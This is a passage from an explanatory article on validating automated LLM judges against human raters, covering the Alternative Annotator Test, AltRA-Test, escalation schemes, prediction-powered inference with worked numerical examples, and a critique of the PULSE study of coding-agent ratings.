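These users were simulated, so the scores do not show how often real people have the same experience. But they do show that a check covers only what someone chose to verify, so a user who gives a correct answer a low rating may have noticed something the check left out.

### Where experts part from judges

Specialists can sometimes recognise harm that neither users nor model judges notice. In an early test, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare pairs of answers to 25 questions in their field (*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*). They also recruited ten members of the public for each field and had GPT-4 judge the same pairs.

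| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and members of the public | 80% | 80% |

GPT-4's ratings agreed more with the public's than with the specialists', so a developer who checked it only against ordinary users would have trusted it too much. One psychologist objected that an answer gave people a probable diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms. A dietitian criticised another for playing down the dangers of a ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes. GPT-4 often missed such problems and rated answers higher for detail and for following the instructions. Telling it to act as an expert raised its agreement with the specialists by four points in each field and lowered its agreement with the public by four, but changes that small are weak evidence with 25 questions per field.

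Judges have improved since 2024, but newer medical studies still find that their ratings differ from clinicians'. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites one in which more than 400 physicians' ratings of real cases differed substantially from AI evaluators' ratings. In another study it cites, the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria, and combining judges helped little. Judges do better on narrower checks. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites raw agreement of 68% to 99% between judges and people on eight safety questions about medical answers, but presents it as unsettled whether judges can tell if an open-ended answer is complete.

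Experts do not always agree with each other either. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support, two experts rating the replies had a weighted kappa of 0.80 on soothing but only 0.40 on endorsement. Each of two judges had a kappa of 0.63 to 0.72 with the experts' average ratings. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) found that, on AI-written research reports, a judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. That test had only ten pairs of reports, but it gives no reason to prefer one expert's verdict to the judge's.

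### Whom to believe when ratings conflict

When a user and a model judge disagree about tone, length or whether an answer fits the user's situation, the user's rating deserves more weight. So does a user's complaint that the answer did not solve the problem, since the user knows what the problem was. Praise is weaker evidence when the user cannot see the result, lacks the knowledge to check it, or has just been told they were right in a quarrel. A later rating, such as one given after the parcel has arrived or the message has been sent, deserves more trust than one given when the conversation ends.

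An automated judge's rating is more trustworthy than a satisfied user's if the judge has evidence the user couldn't see, such as tool calls or a reliable solution. Without such evidence, the judge's agreement with the user is weak confirmation, because both ratings may be based on the same confident reply. Even with the evidence, the judge can miss an error, as it did with the t-shirts, so a direct check of the order should override both ratings.

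In medicine and other specialised fields, an expert's warning about a specific danger should outweigh approval from users and model judges until someone has investigated it. An expert's general preference for one answer should carry less weight, particularly when other experts disagree. Users still know more than experts about their own circumstances, such as whether they can afford the food a dietitian recommends.

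## Whether a judge can stand in for users

Developers can't ask a person about every answer, so many let an automated judge rate most of them. The usual argument for doing so has three premises:

1. The judge agrees with people as often as people agree with each other.
2. A rater who agrees with people that often is as good as a person.
3. People's verdicts are what the developer wants to know.

If all three are true, the argument goes, the judge may replace the people.

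### From agreement to replacement

The first premise holds for only some tasks. In *ReFigBench*, the judge matched people's decisive choices 72.4% of the time, more often than two annotators matched each other. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, a judge did as well as people at deciding whether a summary was complete, but worse at deciding whether it was concise and faithful to the meeting.

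Many researchers never check whether a judge agrees with people on their own task. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports that 13 of 49 studies used no human expert. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a project that ran a judge in 18 languages and assumed its preferences were correct. Defenders of judges can reply that this is a fault in how people use them, since any developer can measure agreement on their own task.

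The second premise is weaker, because an overall agreement rate can hide the errors that matter most. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could check BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence should be grammatical and the other not. About 5.5% of the pairs were faulty. The models agreed with the majority of a separate group of people on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, compared with 93.4% for a panel of five people. But the models found only 9% to 20% of the faulty pairs, while a single person found 47%. A model that passed every pair would have found no faulty pairs and still agreed with the majority about 95% of the time.

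People found more faults partly because they flagged far more pairs, and only 16% of the pairs that one person flagged were faulty. The best model scored 0.254 on F1, which combines the share of faults found with the share of flags that are right, and one person scored 0.239. The sensible reply to the objection is for developers to test separately for the failures they care about, then decide how many false alarms they can accept.

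A judge may also err mostly in one direction. On the meeting summaries, in 87% to 94% of the cases where two annotators agreed with each other but not with the judge, the judge had accepted something they rejected. As with rankings, rating more summaries would not remove such a bias.

The third premise fails when people approve of an answer that didn't work, as with the unchanged t-shirt order. It also doesn't specify whose ratings count. Testing whether a judge can replace people requires several ratings of each answer, but most answers have only one user, so the people in these tests are usually panel raters, who don't know why the user asked. This may not matter if the developer wants to know whether answers are clear or polite, but it does matter if the developer wants to know whether they solved the user's problem.

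Even if all three premises are true, they support replacing one human rater, but not all of them. A judge that is as good as one person can still be worse than the majority of three people who make different mistakes. And if nobody else rates the answers, nobody will notice when the judge gets worse. These are reasons to keep some human ratings, but not to reject the judge.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

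An agreement rate doesn't show how close to human agreement is close enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one person. For each item, work out how well the judge matches the remaining people, and how well the person left out matches them. For verdicts such as A or B, this is the share of the remaining people who gave the same verdict. For scores, it depends on the distance from their scores.
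2. Calculate ρ<sup>f</sup>, the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the person, and ρ<sup>h</sup>, the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge. Items on which they did equally well count towards both.
3. Test whether ρ<sup>f</sup> is significantly higher than ρ<sup>h</sup> − ε. The allowance ε lets a judge be slightly worse because it costs less. Calderon and colleagues used 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
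4. Repeat this for each person. Then apply the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which sets stricter limits on the p-values so that, on average, no more than 5% of the judge's wins are false.
5. Divide the number of wins by the number of people. The judge passes if this *winning rate* is at least 0.5.

Suppose three people and the judge each choose the better answer in the same set of pairs, with no ties allowed. A pair counts against the judge only if all three people agree and the judge differs. It counts in the judge's favour only if the judge agrees with two people and the third disagrees, and then only in the comparison with that third person.

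All three people agree on 66 pairs, and the judge differs from them on eight. Ana is the odd one out on 10 pairs, Ben on six and Carla on 18. The judge sides with the other two on eight, four and 14 of these. With ε at 0.1, the results are:

| Person left out | Judge did better | Person did better | Equal | p-value | Limit after correction | Judge wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 14 | 8 | 78 | under 0.001 | 0.009 | Yes |
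| Ana | 8 | 8 | 84 | 0.007 | 0.018 | Yes |
| Ben | 4 | 8 | 88 | 0.043 | 0.027 | No |

The p-values come from a paired t-test:

$$t = \frac{(\rho^h - \rho^f) - \varepsilon}{s / \sqrt{n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of items and *s* is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. For Ana, ρ<sup>h</sup> and ρ<sup>f</sup> are both 0.92 and *s* is 0.40, so *t* is −0.1 / 0.040, or about −2.5.

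The judge beats two of the three people, so its winning rate is 0.67 and it passes. With three people, the rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so a judge must beat at least two of them to meet the 0.5 threshold. Without the correction, the judge would also have beaten Ben, because the p-value for that comparison is below the usual 0.05.

The allowance for cost, ε, matters much more. The judge beats none of the three people when ε is 0 and all three when it is 0.2, so a developer could get almost any result by choosing ε after seeing the data. *LEXam* (2025), a test built from law exams, avoided this problem by setting ε to 0. It compared a judge that combined several models with three legal experts on 50 answers, and the judge beat all three.

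Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority verdict or, for scores, the average. Such a judge would outperform any individual but never express a minority view. It would suit a developer who wants one verdict per answer, but it would not show how many users would object.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompt. The exception appears to be MT-Bench, the only dataset in which people chose between two chatbots' conversations. GPT-4o matched the majority of experts on 68% of those comparisons, while two experts matched each other on 66%, so comparing agreement rates alone would have favoured GPT-4o. But with its basic prompt it beat none of the three experts, even with ε at 0.2. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o was worse than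 the experts, because each comparison had only about two expert votes, and leaving out one expert usually left only one other to compare with.

Inconsistent annotators make the test harder to pass, because their verdicts are harder to match. But a developer can make a judge look good by comparing it with weak annotators. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed with each other, and to use an ε below 0.1 and more items if agreement was low.

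### Mixed panels in AltRA-Test

The Alternative Annotator Test compares the judge with one person at a time, so each person has to label many of the same items as the others. But crowdworkers often rate only a few items. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for such data. It checks whether replacing one person on a panel with the judge makes the panel agree less.

A computer draws a random sample of the items, with repeats allowed, and picks three human ratings for each. It calculates the panel's chance-corrected agreement, *R<sub>h</sub>*. It then replaces one of the three ratings on each item with the judge's and calculates the agreement of this mixed panel, *R<sub>m</sub>*. It does this hundreds of times, and the judge passes if the following holds in at least about 95% of the rounds:

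$$R_m - R_h + 0.1\,(1 - R_h) > 0$$

The last term, the allowance for cost, lets disagreement rise by up to a tenth. If the human panel's agreement is 0.50, the mixed panel's must stay above 0.45. The judge is in two of the three pairs of raters on a three-member panel, so its agreement with individual people must be about 0.43, plus a margin for chance.

In simulations with 200 items, 98% of judges that were more accurate than the people passed the test, compared with fewer than 5% of less accurate judges. With 100 items, 88% of the more accurate judges passed. Most real models that passed with 300 items needed only 70 to 150 to pass.

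Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). With each model's best prompt, they passed in 95 (47%). I trust the lower figure more, because trying several prompts gives a judge several chances to pass by luck. The task mattered more than the model. Every judge passed on restaurant reviews, and none did on persuasiveness, where replacing one person with a judge lowered agreement from 0.31 to 0.18 or less.

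The test's most important limit, which Omar and colleagues acknowledge, is that it cannot detect errors the judge shares with people. If three raters and a judge all believe a false claim about interest rates, they will still all agree when the judge replaces one of the raters. The researchers could check accuracy on one set of labelled photographs because it had a separate answer key, which most chatbot answers lack. On that set, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

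A pass also means little when people hardly agree with each other. A judge that answers at random cuts a three-person panel's agreement to about a third. If that agreement was only 0.05, the loss is about 0.03, and the judge would still pass because the test allows a loss of 0.095. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement was lower than that in most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs.

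A model can pass the test when everyone's ratings are pooled but still fit one group poorly. On a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, four models passed overall. When the researchers repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma-3-12B passed in all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two GPT-5.6 models failed among Latinx raters.

### Too few shared labels

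With AltRA-Test, the same people no longer have to rate every item, but each item still needs at least three human ratings. Each Arena battle has one voter, so a developer testing a judge on Arena's prompts would have to show each pair of answers to at least two more people.

Giving each person different items saves money but makes human agreement hard to measure. If two people divide 1,000 answers between them and both rate only 5% of them, their agreement can be measured on only 50 answers. An agreement rate of 80% on 50 answers has a margin of error of 11 points, which could be too wide to distinguish a good judge from a poor one. If both people rate 25% of the answers, the margin is five points.

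SnipVote's *LLM Judge Validation Under Sparse Overlap* (2026), an AI-written summary of a research paper with the same title, reports that decisions about whether to use a judge can be wrong 25% of the time with 5% overlap. At the same overlap, the choice of the best of ten judges can be wrong 65% of the time, compared with 90% for random guessing. The summary recommends about 25% overlap for judges that are not borderline. Spreading the shared items across informative categories, instead of choosing them at random, can halve the number of good judges rejected. The summary doesn't explain how the paper arrived at these rates, and they probably depend on how many items there are and how close the judges are, so I would not use 25% overlap as a general rule.

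Some fields have too few experts for even this much labelling. In *Vintage Code, Modern Judges*, Fandina, Amram and colleagues (2025) propose a way to use a small number of expert labels to check automated judges of code in old languages such as COBOL. They warn that unchecked judges can reinforce each other's mistakes.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

A judge that passes a test will still misjudge some answers. A common safeguard is to accept its verdict only when it is confident and send the other answers to a person or a stronger model. Jung, Brahman and Choi's *Trust or Escalate* (2025) uses this approach and aims to guarantee a minimum level of agreement with people.

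How much work this saves depends on how strict the guarantee is. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined what share of AI agents' task records a judge could rate alone while keeping its error rate below 10%. A simple calculation can put the share at 98%, but the judge's error rate then exceeded the limit in 17.5% of trials with resampled tasks. The calculation treats every record as independent, although many agents had attempted the same tasks and a judge that misreads a task may misjudge every record of it. A method that accounted for these shared tasks let a small trained judge rate 30% to 59% of the records alone.

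Sending doubtful cases to another model is cheaper. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a low-cost judge passed its uncertain cases to a leading one, and the pair kept 99% of the leading judge's accuracy. But neither kind of escalation catches the first judge's confident mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that in 82 of 84 confident errors by a judge of this low-cost type, the median verdict of three other models was the same wrong answer. Some of these may be mistakes in the human labels, which would make all four judges look wrong together. Either way, a second model's agreement provides little reassurance.

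A second judge is still useful for choosing which responses people should check, provided they also check some on which the judges agree. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial models, DeepSeek and Claude judged the same 3,000 responses and disagreed on 252. One author labelled those 252 and another 252 on which the judges agreed, without seeing either judge's verdict. After weighting the two groups by how common they were, the study found that DeepSeek matched the human labels on 91.4% of responses. The figures imply that about three-fifths of DeepSeek's errors were on responses where Claude agreed with it, so checking only the disagreements would have missed them.

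Choosing cases by uncertainty has a further problem, because a judge's uncertainty can come either from too little information about what experts think or from disagreement among the experts. More labels reduce only the first kind. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates the two with a formula that treats the judge's prediction as worth a certain number of human labels. If the judge predicts an even split and nobody has labelled the item, a few labels could change the estimate a lot, but another label would hardly change it if 50 people had already labelled the item and split evenly.

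Lail tested this on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. The model predicted how people's labels would split, and the rules for choosing pairs used up to ten of each pair's labels. Collecting more labels for the 10% of pairs with the highest estimated ignorance reduced error by 15.0 units, compared with 8.2 for the pairs with the highest total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels reduced it by 14.3, so a developer may not need the formula.

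A judge's stated confidence can be a misleading guide to its accuracy. In another of Lail's tests, GPT-5.6 Terra predicted rolls of loaded dice from written descriptions. Its stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when it had no information about a die, and 15 when the description let it predict almost perfectly.

### Checking again after a change

A judge that passed an earlier test may behave differently after its model or prompt changes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that scores can change when only the judge has changed, so a higher score may not reflect better answers. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models decide whether 600 answers were correct. More detailed prompts lowered their measure of leniency by 28.9 points and switching models changed it by up to 56.1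 points, but accuracy seldom changed much.

An accuracy check alone can therefore miss the change. A judge that wrongly passes ten answers in 100 and a judge that wrongly fails ten are both right 90% of the time, but their pass rates differ by 20 points. After any change, developers should run the old and new versions of the judge on the same human-labelled answers and compare how many answers each wrongly passes and how many it wrongly fails.

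Anyone using a judge in place of users should check it again when the chatbot changes, even if the judge stays the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that applying the same correction for a judge's errors to different chatbots can make a worse chatbot appear better, with high apparent confidence. This can happen if, for example, the judge overlooks more of one chatbot's mistakes than another's.

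MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, used fixed test sets to revise 21 judges that monitor its products. Before the revision, only 0.6% of the judges' flags were correct, so staff spent most of their time on false alarms. According to *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), the company softened the instructions, chose a suitable model for each judge, and raised a flag only when repeated runs all failed an answer. The share of correct flags rose to 49%, and the judges still caught every case in a set of invented, very serious failures. That set doesn't test whether the softer instructions made the judges miss more of the milder failures.

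### Reading one disputed answer

Suppose a passenger asks a rail company's chatbot whether their discount card is valid on the 8:15 train tomorrow. The chatbot answers yes and adds a page of conditions. The passenger clicks thumbs-down, but the judge gives the answer 5 out of 5.

The developer should first look up the card's terms, which takes a minute and could settle the question whatever the two ratings were. If the card isn't valid on that train, the judge was wrong, and the developer should run it again with the terms included. If the judge now fails the answer, it had lacked the information, and the developer should supply the terms for every question of this kind. If it still passes the answer, a person should rate such questions until the developer finds a better judge. Either way, the developer should add the case to the fixed test set.

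If the card is valid, the next check is whether the passenger and the judge saw the same text. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes an audit that found cut-off answers that were not apparent from the raw scores. If the passenger's screen showed only half the answer, the two ratings apply to different texts, and a difference between them is not a disagreement.

If they saw the same text, the developer can show the question and answer to three people, without either rating:

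| What the three people think | Most likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| All find it good | The passenger needed something the text doesn't show, or clicked the wrong button | Read their next message, or ask them |
| All find it poor | The judge missed a fault that people notice | Look for the same fault in other answers the judge passed |
| They disagree | Reasonable people differ about this answer | Do not count it as the judge's error |

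Three people will all agree a quarter of the time even when opinion is evenly divided, so a unanimous result on one answer is only a reason to investigate further. It would be stronger evidence if the same raters usually agreed with each other, as Tiwari's nine annotators did.

Suppose all three find the answer good, but the passenger's next message is "So is that a yes?" The passenger probably wanted a shorter answer. One case doesn't show that the judge generally rates long answers too highly.

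## Combining a few human ratings with many automated ones

*Prediction-powered inference* is a statistical method that lets developers use a judge's ratings without assuming they are accurate. The judge rates a large number of answers, and people rate a small random sample of them. The developer uses the sample to estimate how far the judge's average is from people's, then corrects for the difference.

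### Subtracting the judge's error

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a chatbot's answers people would call good. People rate 200 randomly chosen answers and approve 70% of them. The judge approves 80% of the same 200 answers, and 76% of 10,000 others that nobody has rated. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take the judge's average on the unrated answers, 0.76.
2. Find its error on the rated answers. It gave 0.80 where people gave 0.70, so it was 0.10 too high.
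3. Subtract the error, which leaves 0.66.

The combined estimate is lower than the 0.70 from human ratings alone because the judge scored the 200 human-rated answers four points higher than the other 10,000. The sample probably contained a higher share of good answers than usual.

The general formula is

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\bar{J}_{\text{unrated}} - \bar{J}_{\text{rated}})$$

Here *Ȳ* is the average human rating, the two *J̄* terms are the judge's average ratings, and λ is the weight given to the judge. In the example, a weight of one gives 0.70 + (0.76 − 0.80) = 0.66, as before, and a weight of zero gives the human average, 0.70. The original method had no weight, so a poor judge could make the estimate less precise than human ratings alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) added the weight to prevent this.

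If people rate a random sample, the judge's two averages differ only by chance. If the judge rates answers ten points too high, both averages are ten points too high, and the bias cancels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is therefore unbiased for any fixed weight, even when the judge is biased.

The weight that makes the estimate most precise is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y, J)}{(1 + n/N)\operatorname{Var}(J)}$$

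where *n* is the number of rated answers and *N* the number of unrated ones. Suppose people and the judge both approve 134 of the 200 answers, only people approve 6, only the judge approves 26, and neither approves the other 34. The correlation between their ratings is then 0.6, and the best weight is about 0.67.

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.76 | ±0.008 |
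| People alone | 0.70 | ±0.064 |
| Both, weight of 1 | 0.66 | ±0.054 |
| Both, weight of 0.67 | 0.67 | ±0.051 |

Using the judge alone gives by far the smallest margin of error, but that margin doesn't account for the judge's bias. The corrected figure is an average, so it doesn't show which of the 10,000 answers the judge rated wrongly.

### What a judge is worth

Some of the variation in human ratings is predictable from the judge's ratings, and the rest is not. Rating more answers with the judge reduces the uncertainty from the first part, while only more human ratings can reduce the uncertainty from the second. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

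$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{\rho^2}{1 + n/N}\right)$$

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and people's. When there are many more unrated answers than rated ones, the variance falls by about ρ². The width of the interval depends on the square root of the variance, so it shrinks less:

| Correlation | Interval narrower by | What 200 human ratings become worth |
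|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% | 220 |
| 0.6 | 20% | 313 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 556 |

A judge that matches 65% of votes between two evenly matched chatbots has a correlation of only about 0.3 with those votes. Adding its ratings to 200 votes improves the estimate as much as 20 more votes would. But if the weight on its ratings is fixed at one, the interval is about 18% wider than with votes alone.

Having the judge rate more answers soon helps very little. With ten answers rated only by the judge for every one rated by a person, the variance has already fallen by 91% of the most it could. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested this on product search by estimating how many of the top four results were relevant. Adding a judge's ratings of 60,000 searches to 30 human-labelled ones cut the standard error by 21%, from 4.45 to 3.50.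 Rating 3,000 searches worked nearly as well, and would cost about $47 at the same price per search, compared with $946 for the 60,000.

Divekar also used the method at Amazon to rank three versions of a search system, with 100 human labels and 8,400 judge ratings. A live test with customers confirmed the order, and the winning version raised daily sales by about 4%. A random guess would get the order right one time in six, so the match is encouraging but weak evidence that the method works.

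With very few human ratings, the best weight is uncertain because developers estimate it from those same ratings. *Regression for the Mean* (2024) shows that this can cancel much of the gain. For such cases, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, propose estimating how often the judge catches a bad answer and how often it wrongly flags a good one, and restricting both rates to a range that is plausible given the human labels. This adds a little bias but makes the estimate more stable. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods. A version that treated the judge's confident and unconfident verdicts separately did up to about 30% better than the strongest alternative, mostly when labels were scarce.

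### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a result for cases where the judge model is no better at judging than the rated model is at its own task. In these cases, adding the judge's ratings helps no more than doubling the number of human ratings would.

The proof assumes that every answer is either good or bad and that people rate a random sample. The model's score is the share of its answers that are good, and the proof applies when the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than that score. Under these conditions, no unbiased method that uses only the human and judge scores can beat the limit.

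Suppose a chatbot gives 900 good answers out of 1,000, and the judge agrees with people on 900 of the 1,000. How much the judge helps depends on which 100 answers it gets wrong:

| The judge's 100 mistakes | What 200 human ratings become worth |
|---|---|
| It rejects 100 good answers and catches every bad one | 360 |
| It rejects 50 good answers and misses 50 bad ones | 249 |
| It approves everything and misses all 100 bad ones | 200 |

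Even in the first case, only half of the answers the judge rejects are bad. All three judges have a 90% agreement rate. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can have any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100% and still add nothing to the human ratings.

The gains in their experiments were mostly below the limit, often far below it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, judges more than doubled the effective sample size mainly when leading models of 2024 rated the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts increased it by less than a factor of two for all six chatbots.

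The limit does not apply when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model it rates. If it makes half as many, its ratings could be worth up to four times the human data. The judge is most likely to be more accurate when checking an answer is easier than producing it, for instance when it has a reference solution or a record of the tool calls. Newer judges alone will not remove the limit, because the chatbots they rate are improving too.

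The proof often doesn't cover votes between two chatbots either, because the model's score is then its win rate, which may be only 50%, and most judges agree with more than half of all votes. The practical result is still similar. If votes and the judge's mistakes are evenly split between the two chatbots, a judge must agree with more than 85% of votes to help more than doubling the number of human votes would.

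Developers could also get more from a judge by collecting human ratings where it is least reliable. But when Dorner and colleagues tested dividing the items into groups, the gain rarely rose above a factor of two for leading models. The proof also doesn't cover methods that accept some bias, such as the one by Shen and colleagues.

### PULSE and the ratings of a coding agent

In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) used prediction-powered inference on ratings from real users. Their system, PULSE, collected ratings of OpenHands, an open-source agent that writes and edits software. Several of the researchers work for the company behind OpenHands.

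Each time the agent finished a piece of work, the chat window showed a prompt to rate it from one to five stars. About 15,000 users held more than 36,000 sessions and rated 1,747 of them (5%), with an average of 4.07 stars.

To estimate the missing ratings, the researchers described each session by 15 features, including the user's mood, the number of messages, signs that the agent had ignored an instruction, and whether it had pushed code to a shared repository. A language model judged most of the features, and a program counted the others. The researchers then trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the star ratings from these features. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.29 with the actual ratings, compared with 0.14 to 0.23 for language models that read the whole session and rated it directly.

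The researchers ran four tests that randomly assigned each new conversation to one of two versions of the agent. They estimated average satisfaction for each version and subtracted one from the other. The table gives the differences with their 95% intervals.

| Change to the agent | Ratings alone | With predictions | Interval narrower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 replaces Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +3.9% (−4.0 to +11.8) | +5.0% (+2.0 to +8.1) | 61.5% |
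| GPT-5 replaces Claude Sonnet 4 | −7.5% (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9% (−11.6 to −2.1) | 26% |
| The agent shows its plan | +5.3% (−0.3 to +10.9) | +3.1% (+1.4 to +4.9) | 65% |
| The agent summarises its history at a different point | +3.2% (−4.7 to +11.0) | +5.8% (−1.6 to +13.2) | 5.5% |

The intervals narrowed by about 40% on average, much more than the method should achieve with these predictions. A correlation of 0.29 narrows an interval by about 4%, and a reduction of 61.5% would require a correlation of about 0.92. When the researchers replaced the random forest with logistic regression, the correlation was 0.24 and the intervals narrowed by 3% to 6%, close to what the formula predicts.

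One likely reason is that a random forest can almost memorise the ratings it learns from. The method assumes that the predictor's errors on rated sessions are typical of its errors on all sessions. If the forest was trained on the same ratings that were later used to correct it, its errors on those sessions would be misleadingly small and the intervals far too narrow. The researchers kept training and test sessions separate when they measured the correlation, but they don't describe doing so for the four tests. The usual precaution is to split the rated sessions into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others.

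Until someone repeats the analysis that way, a gain of about 4% is a more believable estimate than 40%. Two of the four results depend on which estimate is right, because without the predictions, Claude Sonnet 4's advantage over its predecessor and the benefit of showing a plan could both be due to chance. Users' preference for Claude Sonnet 4 over GPT-5 is more reliable because the ratings alone support it.

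### Users who disagreed with coding benchmarks

Users' preference for Claude Sonnet 4 is surprising because GPT-5 did better on six of the seven benchmarks that the researchers matched to users' tasks. Users preferred Claude on four of the seven types of task. The largest disagreement was on writing code from scratch, where GPT-5 led by 19.0% on the benchmark but trailed by 17.9% in users' ratings.

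Chen, Malhotra and colleagues report a weak negative correlation between the two sets of results, given as −0.18 in their table and −0.11 in their text. But the seven pairs of differences in the table give a correlation of about +0.3. Some task types had as few as 35 ratings, so the breakdown by task is uncertain. A model with better results on most of the benchmarks did get lower ratings overall, but the evidence does not show that better benchmark results go with lower satisfaction.

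The benchmarks mostly give the agent a complete task and no help, while real users correct it as it works. The researchers suggest that users gave up on GPT-5 sooner, citing fewer messages (an average of 14, compared with 19) and a smaller share of rated sessions in which the agent pushed code (45%, compared with 61%). The number of messages is poor evidence for this, because users also sent fewer messages when the agent showed its plan, and they rated that version higher. The drop in pushed code fits the explanation better. Both models date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence of which coding agent people would prefer now.

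### Are rated and unrated sessions alike?

The method depends on rated items being a random sample of all items. In PULSE, users chose whether to rate, so the researchers compared rated and unrated sessions on all 15 features. Only the number of messages differed noticeably, with a rank-biserial correlation of 0.32. If we pick one rated and one unrated session at random, the rated one has more messages about 66% of the time. For the other features, the correlation was around 0.1 or less.

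The check is reassuring about what the features measure, but it can't show whether satisfied users were more likely to leave a rating than dissatisfied users whose sessions looked the same. Suppose half of all users are satisfied, and 10% of them leave a rating, compared with 5% of the others. Two-thirds of the ratings will then come from satisfied users. A perfect predictor would correct for this by scoring the unrated sessions lower, but a weak one would leave most of the error in place. In one company's support chats, a language model's estimates suggested that customers who left ratings were more satisfied than those who didn't.

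*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) simulated this problem with house prices, making expensive houses more likely to be in the labelled sample. Every version of the method gave biased results, and the bias generally grew as the selection became stronger. Estimates from the labelled houses alone, without the predictions, were also biased.

Comparing two versions of an agent is more reliable than estimating satisfaction with one, because any bias that affects both versions equally cancels out. But if one version annoys people so much that they leave without rating it, the remaining ratings will make that version look better than it is.

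Developers can correct for differences between the conversations users rated and the rest only if they have measured those differences. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) proposes estimators that make this correction. In PULSE, the correction would give less weight to ratings from long conversations, which are overrepresented.

Users who choose to rate their own sessions are a self-selected sample. A developer can avoid this problem by assigning panel raters a random sample of sessions, but those raters have to guess what the user wanted. One compromise is to pick sessions at random and pay the users to rate them, which should reduce the self-selection but won't remove it if some refuse.

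A smaller problem is that some people rate more than one session. Someone who gives five stars to everything adds less information in ten sessions than ten different people would. Treating one person's ratings as independent therefore makes the interval too narrow. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts both the weight and the interval to ratings that come in groups. In PULSE, only about 13% of users rated more than one session, so the effect was probably small.

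### Leaderboards that choose their own pairs

Arena can choose which pairs to show based on earlier votes. This is efficient because votes on closely matched or new models are often the most useful. But it breaks the assumption of random sampling, so Sargent and colleagues developed PP-Rank, a version of prediction-powered inference for such leaderboards.

Real preferences never fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Chatbot A may do better against B than their scores would predict, and worse against C. The best-fitting scores then depend on how often each pair appears, so changing those frequencies can change the ranking, even with unlimited votes.

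PP-Rank corrects for the schedule with *inverse-probability weights*. If a pair had a 1 in 50 chance of appearing, a vote on it counts 50 times. If the chance was 1 in 5, it counts five times. On average, every pair then has equal influence. In simplified form, the estimated win rate for a pair *a* is

$$\hat{p}_a = \lambda_a \bar{J}_a + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t:\,A_t = a}\frac{Y_t - \lambda_a J_t}{\pi_t(a)}$$

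Here *J̄<sub>a</sub>* is the judge's average verdict on prompts without votes, *T* is the total number of battles, and the sum covers the battles in which pair *a* appeared. *Y<sub>t</sub>* is the user's vote, *J<sub>t</sub>* is the judge's prediction of it, and π<sub>t</sub>(*a*) is the pair's chance of appearing. The second part corrects the judge's error, as in the first example.

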